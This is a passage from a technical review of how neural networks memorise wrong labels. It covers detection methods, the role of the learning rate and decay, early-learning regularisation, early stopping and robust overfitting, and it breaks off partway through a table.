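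*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that works on a finished network without early checkpoints. It uses the gradient of each example's loss. Fitting an example shrinks its gradient but preserves much of its pattern across the weights. That pattern depends on both the image's content and its label, so a cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither class.

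For example i with label y, let g be the gradient over a chosen set of weights. The method first removes the gradient's size:

q_i(y) = |g| / (sum of all entries of |g|).

It then averages these patterns over all examples labelled c to get a class pattern μ_c, and scores how well the example fits its label:

m_i(y) = cos(q_i(y), μ_y) − the largest cos(q_i(y), μ_c) over the other classes c.

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. The method picks the class a, other than the label y, whose pattern is closest. It then recalculates the gradient as if a were the label and flags the example if m_i(a) > m_i(y).

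Li and colleagues tested this on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a copy of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After a vision transformer had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, the method flagged 72% of them, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Comparing the network's predictions with the labels found only 1% of the wrong labels. The method flagged about 30% of all examples (40.2% × 0.72/0.97), so the flagged share underestimates the true noise rate. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, the estimates ranged from 54% to 96% of the true rate.

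A flagged label is probably wrong, but the network may not have memorised it. Counting the flagged examples for which the network still predicts the given label gives an estimate of memorisation. The image experiments used pretrained networks without batch normalisation, a common layer that makes one example's output depend on the rest of its batch during training. These experiments therefore don't show how well the method works on a typical ResNet trained from scratch.

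### Random-label prediction heads

An engineer can also measure a network's capacity to memorise without changing any of its training labels. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each training image a second label, drawn at random from n possibilities and fixed for the whole run. An extra output layer, called a head, takes the network's last internal representation of the image and learns to predict this random label. Its loss is

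L = −log p,

where p is the probability that the head assigns to the image's random label. Only the head's weights change in response to this loss, so the rest of the network trains normally. The score is the head's accuracy, and guessing would give 1/n.

The method is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For two classes it is

E[largest value of (1/m) × Σ σ_i·h(x_i) over all functions h in the family],

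where each σ_i is +1 or −1 at random and m is the number of examples. Nobody can search all the functions that a large network could represent, so the head's accuracy serves as an approximation.

On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head on a vision transformer reached about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy separated, at around epoch 20. To check whether the head's early accuracy was low only because it needed more training, Becker and colleagues froze the network after each epoch and trained a new head from scratch. The early accuracy stayed low. In runs with 10% wrong labels, stronger dropout, weight decay or label smoothing (training towards less than full certainty) lowered both the head's accuracy and the network's accuracy on the wrong labels.

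However, the 70% came from a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet labels, so the score measures how well the network can tell individual images apart, not how many wrong labels it has memorised. On CIFAR-100, the head's scores for individual images had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman's memorisation scores, although repeated estimates of the head's scores agreed well, at about 0.9. Becker and colleagues see the low correlation as a strength because their measure does not depend on whether memorising an image helps generalisation, but it is a serious limitation for studying label noise.

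The score also depends on the head's size and position. In a single-layer head, n determines both how hard the task is and how many weights are available for it. On CIFAR-100, a head with 1,024 labels could learn them only for small subsets of the data, while a larger head reached 100% on the full set. Scores are therefore comparable only when n and the dataset size are the same. When Becker and colleagues trained the transformer with a penalty that increased with the success of a head on layer 12, the score fell at that layer but rose in layers 2 to 6, so a single head at the end can miss memorisation in earlier layers.

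### How easily a network fits a random batch

Forouzesh and colleagues start from the observation that a network that has memorised many wrong labels learns new wrong labels quickly. They took a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and trained it further on a photograph of a deer labelled "cat". It needed 99 steps to learn the wrong label, while a network of the same design trained with 50% label noise needed two.

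Their measure, called susceptibility, turns this into a cheap check during training. Before training, pick one batch of images and give them random labels. After each epoch, copy the network, train the copy for one step on that batch, record how much its loss falls, and discard the copy. Susceptibility is the average fall so far:

ζ(t) = (1/t) × Σ [loss on the random batch before the step − loss after it], summed over epochs 1 to t.

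Across many network designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the correlation between ζ and accuracy on the mislabelled examples was 0.884. In a narrower comparison of three training methods for one small network, it was 0.636. Forouzesh and colleagues also tried datasets with natural label errors. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing photographs labelled from the accompanying text, runs with high training accuracy averaged 61.8% on the test set when ζ was low and 57.9% when it was high. The true training labels were unavailable, so this test supports using ζ to choose between runs but doesn't directly confirm that ζ tracks memorisation on this dataset.

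A network that gives the same output for every image will have a low ζ too, so Forouzesh and colleagues combine ζ with training accuracy. The score also depends on the learning rate, because a small SGD step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. A run with a tenth of the learning rate would score about a tenth as much, even if both networks fit wrong labels equally easily. Averaging over epochs keeps the score informative when the rate approaches zero late in a run, but it doesn't make runs with different rates comparable. The test step should therefore use the same learning rate in every run.

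None of these measures can replace an adversarial attack. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, Forouzesh and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy on the mislabelled examples and the success rate of an attack. Memorised noise can make a network brittle, as Nakkiran's example with squares shows, but other differences between networks may hide the effect. Testing for both memorised noise and predictive but brittle features also requires the relabel-and-retrain test.

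### Common errors

Training software usually reports accuracy on augmented images, which have been randomly cropped or altered, and averages it over an epoch while the weights keep changing. This figure can understate memorisation because a network may reproduce a wrong label for the original image but not for an altered copy. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, makes the figure even harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues therefore measured memorisation in a separate pass over the training set, with mixup off and the weights fixed. They still found substantial memorisation at the strongest mixup setting they tried.

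**Ignoring class-dependent noise.** If annotators often label wolves "husky", a network can learn this pattern and apply it to new wolves. It will then match many wrong labels without memorising individual photographs. Using κ instead of M corrects for confusions that affect a whole class. It doesn't help when the errors depend on the image, such as when annotators mislabel only wolves in snow, because the network can then use the image to predict which labels are wrong.

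Using high loss to identify label noise can count hard examples as noise, because an unusual but correctly labelled photograph can also have a high loss. Suppose 1% of 50,000 labels are wrong and another 5% of the images are correctly labelled but hard. If all of these images have high losses, a list of high-loss examples will contain 500 wrong labels and 2,500 correct ones. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing the neurons linked to memorisation also reduced accuracy on new data, so networks don't seem to separate the two kinds of example either. People can correct for this by checking a random sample of the list. Several independent labels per image help most, because they show whether people disagree about the image or one annotator made a mistake.

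Comparing runs only at equal epochs can mislead. At epoch 20, a run with a low learning rate may show less memorisation simply because it has learned less of everything. Baygorrea and Gomes compared runs with and without label noise, using a statistic that is highest when a network is moderately confident. At equal epochs, the statistic was 9.9 times higher with 20% noise and 20 times higher with 80%. At equal training loss, it was only 1.2 to 1.8 times higher. Equal loss is not a perfect basis either, since the noisy runs took 88 to 200 epochs to reach losses that the clean runs reached in 11 to 30.

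Overall training loss includes the mislabelled examples, so matching two runs on it partly matches them on the memorisation that the test is supposed to compare. When the added errors are known, it is better to compare M at equal loss on the correctly labelled examples, and to report M at the end of training as well.

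## Choosing the initial learning rate

The initial learning rate affects the order in which a network learns patterns, which can change what the finished network relies on. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2020) trained a WideResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The lower rate gave better training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when both learning rates dropped. The run that began at 0.1 then overtook the other and finished with a validation accuracy of 90.41%, against 84.93%.

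### How gradient noise changes the order of learning

To explain this, Li, Wei and Ma built a dataset with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has two parts, and either part may be blank.

The first part can contain a linear pattern, made of random numbers that are shifted slightly in one direction for +1 and in the opposite direction for −1. A single weighted sum of these numbers separates the classes perfectly, but a network needs many examples to find the right weights because the numbers vary randomly.

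The second part can contain a nonlinear pattern, which is one of three nearly identical vectors multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1. The label is +1 for the middle vector z and −1 for its neighbours z + ζ and z − ζ, where ζ is tiny compared with z. A network needs only a few examples to see all three vectors. But no weighted sum can classify them, because the sum for z is always the average of the sums for its neighbours.

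Suppose 20% of the N training examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% contain only the nonlinear pattern and 60% contain both. The network has one hidden layer of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs it; otherwise the neuron is "off" and outputs zero. To classify the nonlinear pattern, the network needs some neurons that are on for z + ζ but off for z, and others that are on for z − ζ but off for z. These three vectors are so close that a slight change in a neuron's weights can spoil this arrangement.

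At a large learning rate, gradient noise keeps making such changes. A neuron that separates z from its neighbour at one step may no longer do so a few steps later, and the updates don't add up to a useful fit. If g is the network's output for the second part, Li, Wei and Ma prove that

g(z + ζ) + g(z − ζ) − 2g(z)

stays close to zero during this stage. A correct classifier would make it clearly negative, since g(z) has to be positive and the other two outputs negative. The linear pattern survives the noise because the same weighted sum works whichever neurons happen to be on.

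The large-rate network therefore learns the linear pattern from all 0.8N examples that contain it and guesses on the other 0.2N. Guessing between two classes gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so the average training loss levels off near 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14. At that point the learning rate drops, and the network learns the nonlinear pattern from the other 0.2N examples. It keeps the linear pattern because few neurons switch on or off after the drop.

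With a small initial learning rate, the network fits the nonlinear pattern almost at once, which also gives it the right answer for the 0.6N examples that contain both patterns. Their loss falls close to zero and their gradients shrink with it, so these examples hardly affect the weights that handle the linear pattern. The network has to learn that pattern from the 0.2N examples that contain only the linear pattern, a quarter of the number available to the large-rate network.

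The formal proof uses more extreme proportions. The number of examples with only the linear pattern is about half the number of dimensions in the data, which is too few to find the right direction. If N is 100 times the number of dimensions, the large-rate network's error is about a tenth of the small-rate network's, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. Li, Wei and Ma train only the first layer of an extremely wide two-layer network. They add Gaussian noise with the same variance for every weight instead of drawing random batches. Real gradient noise depends on the examples in the batch and shrinks as the network fits them.

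### The patch experiment

Li, Wei and Ma then looked for the same effect in a WideResNet trained on altered CIFAR-10 images. They left 10,000 of the 50,000 training images unchanged. They put a 7×7-pixel patch in the centre of the other 40,000, with values that depended on the class, and a fifth of the time they left out the rest of the image. About 20% of the training examples therefore had only the original image, 16% had only a patch and 64% had both. Like the nonlinear pattern, the patches varied little but were hard to separate by class.

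One network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 30 epochs and then at 0.004 for another 30, while the other trained at 0.004 throughout. The small-rate network learned the patch very quickly, while the large-rate network learned it only after the rate fell. The table shows their accuracy on unpatched validation images, along with control runs on ordinary images.

| Training data | 0.004 throughout | 0.1, then 0.004 |
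|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unpatched images | 65% | 76% |
| 10,000 unpatched and 40,000 patched | 69.89% | 87.61% |
| 50,000 unpatched images | 83% | 90% |

The controls test whether the larger rate is simply better for CIFAR-10. At the small rate, increasing the number of unpatched images from 10,000 to 50,000 raises accuracy by 18 points. Adding 40,000 patched images instead gives only 27% of that gain, compared with 83% at the large rate. The small-rate network evidently learned little about the objects in the patched images.

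However, on validation images that included patches, the network trained with the small learning rate scored 92.83%, only 2.5 points below the other network, so an ordinary test set would have hidden most of the problem.

The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a standard network, but it doesn't show how often. Li, Wei and Ma had to tune the patch, because with other settings both networks would have ignored it or both would have overfitted to it. The patch is a shortcut, since ordinary images lack it. It may also be a non-robust feature, because the part that identifies the class is small compared with the random pattern beneath it.

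A separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 supports the role of noise. Li, Wei and Ma added random noise to the inputs of every layer of neurons and gradually reduced it during training. In a single trial with an initial rate of 0.01, this raised validation accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65%, closing most of the gap with the run that began at 0.1. In the patch experiment, similar noise raised the small-rate network's accuracy on unpatched images from 69.89% to 81.36%.

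### Small rates and wrong labels

Other researchers attribute the harm from a small rate to memorised label noise. In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) gave random labels to some of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a 32-layer ResNet for 120 epochs at a constant rate. At a rate of 0.02, test accuracy was high early on but gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels, whereas at 0.2 it stayed high to the end.

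This protection lasted only while the rate stayed high. In another set of runs, Tanaka and colleagues started at 0.2 and divided the rate by ten after epochs 40 and 80. With random labels on 50% of the images, test accuracy peaked at 85.0% and ended at 55.3%. By then the network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. It predicted the true class of 57.6% of the training images, while a network that had fitted every given label would score 55%, because a tenth of the random labels happen to be correct.

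In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the fit to noise directly. They built a ten-class dataset in which half of the examples contain a simple pattern and half a complex one. Each class has 10 simple patterns and 100 complex ones. They fed the two kinds into a WideResNet through different input channels so they could track accuracy on each separately.

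Without noise in this dataset, a small constant rate did about as well as a large initial rate with decay. When You and colleagues made 10% of the data noisy, the small-rate network fitted more of the noise and scored lower on the complex patterns.

### Whether the two explanations describe the same effect

In both explanations, a large learning rate delays the learning of whatever requires a precise fit, and the network learns it once the rate falls. The explanations differ on what a network trained at a small rate learns that it shouldn't, and on what it learns badly as a result.

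| | Li, Wei and Ma | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the data | None | 10% |
| What the small-rate network fits too readily | A predictive pattern, such as the patch | Noise |
| Value of that pattern on new data | High where the pattern is present | None |
| What the network learns less well | The linear pattern, or the objects in the images | Complex patterns |

A rule that a small rate favours anything that varies little and is hard to fit would not cover random wrong labels. Wrong labels are hard to fit, as Nakkiran's squares showed, but random ones don't form a pattern with little variation. The patch gives nearly the same clue in thousands of examples, which all push the weights in the same direction. A random wrong label applies to one image, and similar images with correct labels push the weights the other way.

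The network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately, whereas in Tanaka and colleagues' runs at a learning rate of 0.02, test accuracy rose before memorisation brought it down. Stopping early might therefore prevent memorisation of label noise but would come too late to prevent reliance on the patch. M, the share of mislabelled examples predicted as their wrong label, measures memorisation, while accuracy on images without the patch shows whether the network relies on it.

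### Why a network cannot settle on a steep solution at a large rate

"Hard to fit" does describe both cases, and an argument about stability makes the phrase more precise. Suppose the weights are a distance u from a minimum of the loss, in a direction where the loss has curvature c. The gradient is c·u, so one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

new u = (1 − η·c)·u.

If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the distance from the minimum grows at every step, so the network can't settle there. A rate of 0.1 rules out minima with curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200. A network whose output changes steeply between neighbouring inputs tends to have high curvature, because small changes to its weights greatly change its errors.

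You et al. measured a largest curvature of about 200 in a WideResNet trained on all of CIFAR-10 as a single batch, which removes gradient noise. When they raised the learning rate slightly, training diverged. Lowering the rate during training brought almost no benefit in these runs, so the advantages of a large initial rate may depend on training with small batches.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) applies the stability argument to noisy labels. For two-layer networks with one numerical input, it proves that at any fixed learning rate, no solution that fits every noisy label is stable once there is enough data. The network can settle on such a solution only if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of examples. Doubling the data would therefore cut the highest rate that allows full memorisation to about a quarter.

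In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. These models are trained by denoising score matching, in which they receive training examples with added noise and estimate the score for each one. The score is the direction in which the data become more probable. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training examples.

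The perfect solution points from each noisy input towards a weighted average of the training examples, with most of the weight on the nearest ones. When the noise is weak, the direction flips abruptly halfway between two neighbouring examples. A network needs a very steep function to reproduce these flips, and a large learning rate makes such a function unstable. Wu and colleagues prove that when the noise level σ is small enough, a network can't settle arbitrarily close to the perfect solution if

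η > 4,096·σ² / (μ·n²·Δ),

where n is the number of training examples, Δ is the smallest distance between two of them and μ is the factor that scales the data before the noise is added.

The proof covers only one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. With the limit on weight size that Wu and colleagues suggest, the guaranteed distance from the perfect solution shrinks in proportion to σ²⁰, so the theorem rules out exact memorisation but not a close approximation. Unlike Li, Wei and Ma's explanation, the proof doesn't rely on gradient noise, and it also applies to ordinary gradient descent.

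The effect was larger in the experiments. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The network generated points close to the training examples when the learning rate was 0.05, and points spread more like the true distribution when it was 2. But the large-rate network seems to have learned little more than a Gaussian fitted to the training points, which suited this dataset but might fit a more complicated one badly. Wu and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that a larger rate will give better output.

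### Tests on newer networks and language models

Recent experiments confirm that a large rate can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but they suggest a different reason. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network on images with a built-in shortcut, such as digits whose colour usually predicts the label. The shortcut was wrong for 2.5% or 10% of the training examples. Most networks trained at a constant rate until they reached 100% training accuracy, so the small-rate runs hadn't simply fitted the training data less well.

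Higher learning rates improved accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helped. This was also true for a pretrained Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, trained with the AdamW optimiser to classify photographs of faces and birds. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 trained at a higher rate relied less on image backgrounds, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction.

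Barsbey and colleagues argue that networks first learn an easy shortcut at any learning rate, and that a large rate helps them unlearn it. Large steps quickly make the network's outputs more extreme, so it becomes very confident even on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the confidence of a wrong prediction but shrinks exponentially with the confidence of a correct one. In a two-class task where 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut, those examples account for about 65% of the total loss when the network's output is 2 in favour of the shortcut's answer. If the output rises to 6, they account for more than 99%, and nearly all of the gradient pushes the network away from the shortcut.

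This differs from the patch experiment, in which the network trained at a large learning rate didn't learn the shortcut until the rate fell, probably because colour is easy to fit and the patch was not. The argument about confidence also applies to label noise. A mislabelled example contradicts the network's prediction just as an example without the shortcut does, so its share of the loss should also grow, and less reliance on shortcuts is therefore not evidence that a network has memorised less noise.

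The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from language models. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters (weights) and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on smaller, more specific datasets, using student essays, medical cases and invented job applications. They tested how well someone could distinguish private details in the training data, such as phone numbers, from similar details the model had never seen. Like random labels, these details cannot be predicted from other examples, though they are not errors.

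Memorisation increased with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs, even though the researchers stopped each run when its validation loss was lowest. Higher rates generally also led to more memorisation when the researchers compared runs at equal training loss, so extra training doesn't explain the increase. On the medical cases, memorisation scores at the smallest and largest rates differed by 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation), even after training loss was close to zero in every run.

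The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. That figure comes from the probability a model gives to the private text, which rises when the model becomes more confident about everything. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared each model with another trained at the same learning rate on different records, the gap fell to about 0.1 or less. They suggest that a larger step makes the model store more of each example before other updates can erase it, but they did not test this.

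These results may be compatible with those of Tanaka and colleagues. A rate of 0.2 kept their ResNet from fitting the training set, whereas even the highest rates in the equal-loss comparison let the language models fit almost all of the medical cases. A large rate may limit memorisation only when it is high enough to keep the network from settling. Below that level, raising it could make memorisation faster. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. The language models also differ from the ResNet in being pretrained, and their best checkpoint often came after only a few epochs.

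A small GPT-style model trained from scratch shows a similar pattern. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) tested learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003 on a task with a hidden parity rule. At 0.0001 and 0.0003, the model learned the rule quickly and then memorised training examples. At higher rates, it failed to learn the rule. No rate tested seems to have let the model learn the rule without later memorising examples.

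Networks usually learn real patterns before they fit noise, but this order depends on how they are trained. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic with the whole dataset in each batch fitted wrong labels before correct ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST. The paper suggests that wrong labels can produce larger gradients per example early in training. Full-batch training has no gradient noise, so the result doesn't conflict with Li, Wei and Ma's theory, but it does mean that M can't be assumed to be low early in training.

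### Choosing a range to test

Whether a learning rate counts as large depends on the network, optimiser and dataset. A rate of 0.1 is standard for a WideResNet trained with SGD, but in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, a rate of 0.0005 sharply raised the loss on new data.

The most useful reference point is the convergence threshold, the highest constant rate at which training still settles at a minimum. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) described distinct small-rate and large-rate phases, with the best performance often in a narrow range of large but stable rates. *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (2023) found that the best initial rates are too high for training to converge but too low for it to diverge, and that only a small part of this range gives consistently good results. *Where Do Large Learning Rates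 Lead Us?* (2024) places the best initial rates just above the threshold and reports that lowering the rate in several steps can make up for an initial rate that is somewhat too high. The threshold is a narrow zone, and it can shift with the number of epochs.

An engineer can find a suitable range in two stages:

1. Run short tests at constant rates about a factor of three apart. Continue upwards until training diverges, and downwards until the training loss settles close to its minimum.
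2. Test more closely spaced rates, about a factor of two apart, from just below the threshold to just below divergence. Use the full schedule, several random seeds and a known set of injected wrong labels.

The batch size should stay fixed, because gradient noise depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Lower rates may need more epochs. Wu and colleagues, for example, increased the number of epochs proportionally when they reduced the rate.

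Tanaka and colleagues' results illustrate such a sweep. The figures are validation accuracies for their full method, which starts at a high learning rate and gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions.

| Learning rate | 30% random labels | 70% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| 0.01 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.02 | 91.0% | 82.8% |
| 0.05 | 92.1% | 85.4% |
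| 0.1 | 91.1% | 85.4% |
| 0.2 | 89.0% | 83.8% |

Results were 2 points worse with too low a rate when 30% of the labels were random, and 6 points worse when 70% were. For their main experiments, Tanaka and colleagues selected rates that rose from 0.01 with no noise to 0.12 with 90% noise. Because the method depends on the network not fitting the wrong labels, it may benefit more from high rates than ordinary training does.

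The clearest sign that the learning rate is too high is a training loss that climbs or becomes infinite. A loss that levels off at a high value is harder to interpret, because the network may simply not be memorising noise. The injected labels help to show whether it is also failing to learn useful patterns. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and training accuracy has stalled at 88%. If accuracy on the correctly labelled examples (A) is 97% and M is near zero, the network has learned the useful patterns without memorising the noise. If training accuracy has stalled at 65% and A is only 72%, the network is missing useful patterns too.

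Some useful patterns become learnable only after the rate falls, so a low value of A during the high-rate stage is not conclusive either. If A and test accuracy are still lower than at neighbouring rates after the full schedule, the initial rate was too high. Large differences between seeds also suggest that the rate is too high. Barsbey and colleagues ended their sweeps when any seed diverged or lost more than 25% of its test accuracy.

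## Lowering the learning rate and deciding when to stop

Tanaka and colleagues' runs showed that a network that resists label noise at a high learning rate can memorise it soon after the rate falls. But some useful patterns become learnable only at a lower rate, so an engineer can't just keep the rate high. To decide when to lower the rate or stop training, the engineer needs to know why wrong labels gain influence as training goes on.

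### Why wrong labels take over

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, then learned to predict the wrong labels instead. They proved that the same two stages occur even in a linear classifier.

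Their data form two clusters, one for each class, centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. Each example is the centre of its cluster plus random noise in every dimension. The classifier's gradient is

g = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)·x_i,

where x_i is the input, y_i is 1 if the given label is the first class and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability the classifier assigns to the first class. The difference p_i − y_i determines how strongly each example affects the weights.

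Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start of training, p_i is close to 0.5 for every example, so each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about 0.5. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, and the random parts of the inputs largely cancel out, so the weights move towards v and the classifier begins to predict the true class even for mislabelled examples.

As the classifier learns to predict the true class, the correct labels pull on it less. Once it gives the true class a probability of 90%, a correctly labelled example pulls with a strength of 0.1 and a mislabelled one with 0.9. Per 100 examples, the total pull is then 80 × 0.1 = 8 from the correct labels and 20 × 0.9 = 18 from the wrong ones. The two pulls are equal when the probability of the true class matches the share of correct labels, here 80%. After that, the classifier can lower its loss much further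 only by using the random part of each mislabelled input to identify it.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for clusters with little enough noise, accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99% in the first stage. Full memorisation follows if the data have enough dimensions. With 20% wrong labels, the proof requires between 80% and 100% as many dimensions as examples.

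Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, extended the account to a two-layer convolutional network. Each example has two patches, one with a signal that depends on the true class and one with random noise. They split each neuron's weights into one part aligned with the signal and one aligned with each training example's noise patch, then tracked how these parts grow.

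At the end of the first stage, the signal part is larger than any of the noise parts, so the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the noise-injection test's terms, A and R are 100% and M is zero. As the loss on the correctly labelled examples shrinks, the noise parts catch up with the signal part, and the network fits a fixed share of the wrong labels.

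Han and colleagues also prove that test error is then at least half the label-flipping rate, or 10% if a fifth of the labels in each class are flipped. However, their test examples reuse noise patches from the training set, with fresh noise added. The bound therefore doesn't apply to ordinary test images, which share no such noise.

Both proofs assume a constant learning rate. The first stage takes more steps when that rate is lower, so lowering the rate should by itself delay memorisation. But Han and colleagues also require a rate low enough for the training loss to converge, and Tanaka and colleagues' rate of 0.2 was too high for that. At that rate, wrong labels may already dominate the gradient while large, noisy steps keep the network from settling on the steep solution needed to fit them. Decay removes that obstacle by making the steps smaller. This is an inference from combining the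 two arguments, but it explains why Tanaka and colleagues' network resisted the noise at a constant 0.2 and memorised it when the rate fell.

### Holding on to the early predictions

If the network's early predictions are better than some of its labels, the training loss can include a reward for keeping them. Liu and colleagues' method, early-learning regularisation, stores a running average t_i of the network's predicted probabilities p_i for each training example:

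new t_i = β·t_i + (1 − β)·p_i.

It then adds a term to the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability of the given label):

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/n) × Σ log(1 − p_i·t_i).

Here p_i·t_i is the product of the two probabilities for each class, summed over classes. The new term falls as the prediction moves towards the class to which the network has given the most probability so far.

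Suppose there are two classes, a cat is labelled "dog", and the current prediction and the running average each give "cat" 90%. The cross-entropy gradient for the cat score is +0.9, which pushes the score down. With λ = 3, the value Liu and colleagues chose for random noise on CIFAR-10, the new term contributes −1.2. The total of −0.3 pushes the score slightly up, so the network keeps its prediction. If the cat is labelled correctly, the total is −0.1 − 1.2 = −1.3, so correctly labelled examples keep a strong influence after the network has learned them.

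On CIFAR-10, the method raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% random label noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise. These runs started at a learning rate of 0.02 and divided it by 100 twice. When the learning rate instead cycled between 0.02 and 0.001 every ten epochs, the method reached 91.4% and 80.7%, although those runs were also 30 epochs longer.

The running average is essential. When Liu and colleagues used only the latest prediction as the target, accuracy dropped to 38% with 60% noise. The method also depends on the early predictions being right. If a network learns a shortcut first, as in Li, Wei and Ma's patch experiment at a small learning rate, the same term would presumably help preserve the shortcut.

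### When early stopping improves accuracy

The two-stage account suggests stopping before memorisation begins. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, worked out exactly when this helps for one class of models and found that it often doesn't.

They studied kernel methods, which classify a new input by comparing it with every training example and adding up the weighted similarities. The formula for similarity, called the kernel, stays fixed during training. In their data, a fraction ε of the labels are random, half of them correct by chance, and the other labels follow a linear rule. Training minimises the squared error in infinitely small steps, without regularisation, until the model fits every label. The results are exact in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion.

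In this limit, the kernel behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, of strength μ₁, learns the linear rule shared by all the examples. The other, of strength μ⋆, lets the model adjust its output for each training example separately. Early stopping helps only if

μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

| Random labels (ε) | Labels actually wrong | Early stopping helps if μ₁/μ⋆ is above |
|---|---|---|
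| 10% | 5% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.34 |

If the second part is weak, the model has to distort the shared rule to fit the random labels, which makes its predictions on new data worse. A strong enough second part lets the model fit each random label with little effect on its other predictions. More noise lowers the threshold, so early stopping helps with more kernels. The amount of training data and the starting weights don't affect the threshold.

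Even when early stopping helps, the gain may be small. For a kernel with μ₁/μ⋆ of about 0.73, stopping early helps when more than 26.3% of the labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of the benefit for this kernel has contour lines at only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Above that threshold, a well-chosen ridge penalty, which plays a role similar to weight decay, gives a lower error than stopping at the best time.

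At the threshold, training until the model fits every label gives the lowest test error that any kernel in the family can reach at any stopping time. Below the threshold, fitting every label is still the best choice for that kernel, but another kernel would give a lower test error.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images. Car images with random "cat" or "dog" labels made up 20% of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks did not, and had their best test results after fitting all the random labels.

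They also tried halving the learning rate, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 with and without a higher learning rate, removing momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and switching to Adam. In each case, the large deep networks still lost less accuracy after their best epoch. In another set of runs, the learning rate rose to 0.05, fell smoothly to 0.0005 by epoch 400 and stayed there. Test error levelled off and remained stable, for up to 2,000 epochs in most of the networks.

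Cars are easy to tell from cats and dogs, so a network might memorise them without disturbing the boundary between cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on some of the cats and dogs, and saw the same pattern.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 30-point fall in Tanaka and colleagues' runs. In the tests of training settings, the large networks had roughly 450 weights per training image and had to separate only two classes instead of ten. Either difference might matter, but no experiment here varies them while keeping Tanaka and colleagues' other settings. An engineer therefore can't tell from these results whether memorisation after learning-rate decay will reduce test accuracy.

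Memorisation can be harmful even when test accuracy is stable. Nakkiran's squares network was robust after one epoch but fragile by the end of training.

### Robust overfitting

The closest experimental link between learning-rate decay and non-robust features comes from adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks become less robust on test images if training continues too long, an effect they call robust overfitting.

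On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error, the error rate under attack, dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust error on the training images kept falling. The same thing happened on other datasets.

| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
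|---|---|---|---|
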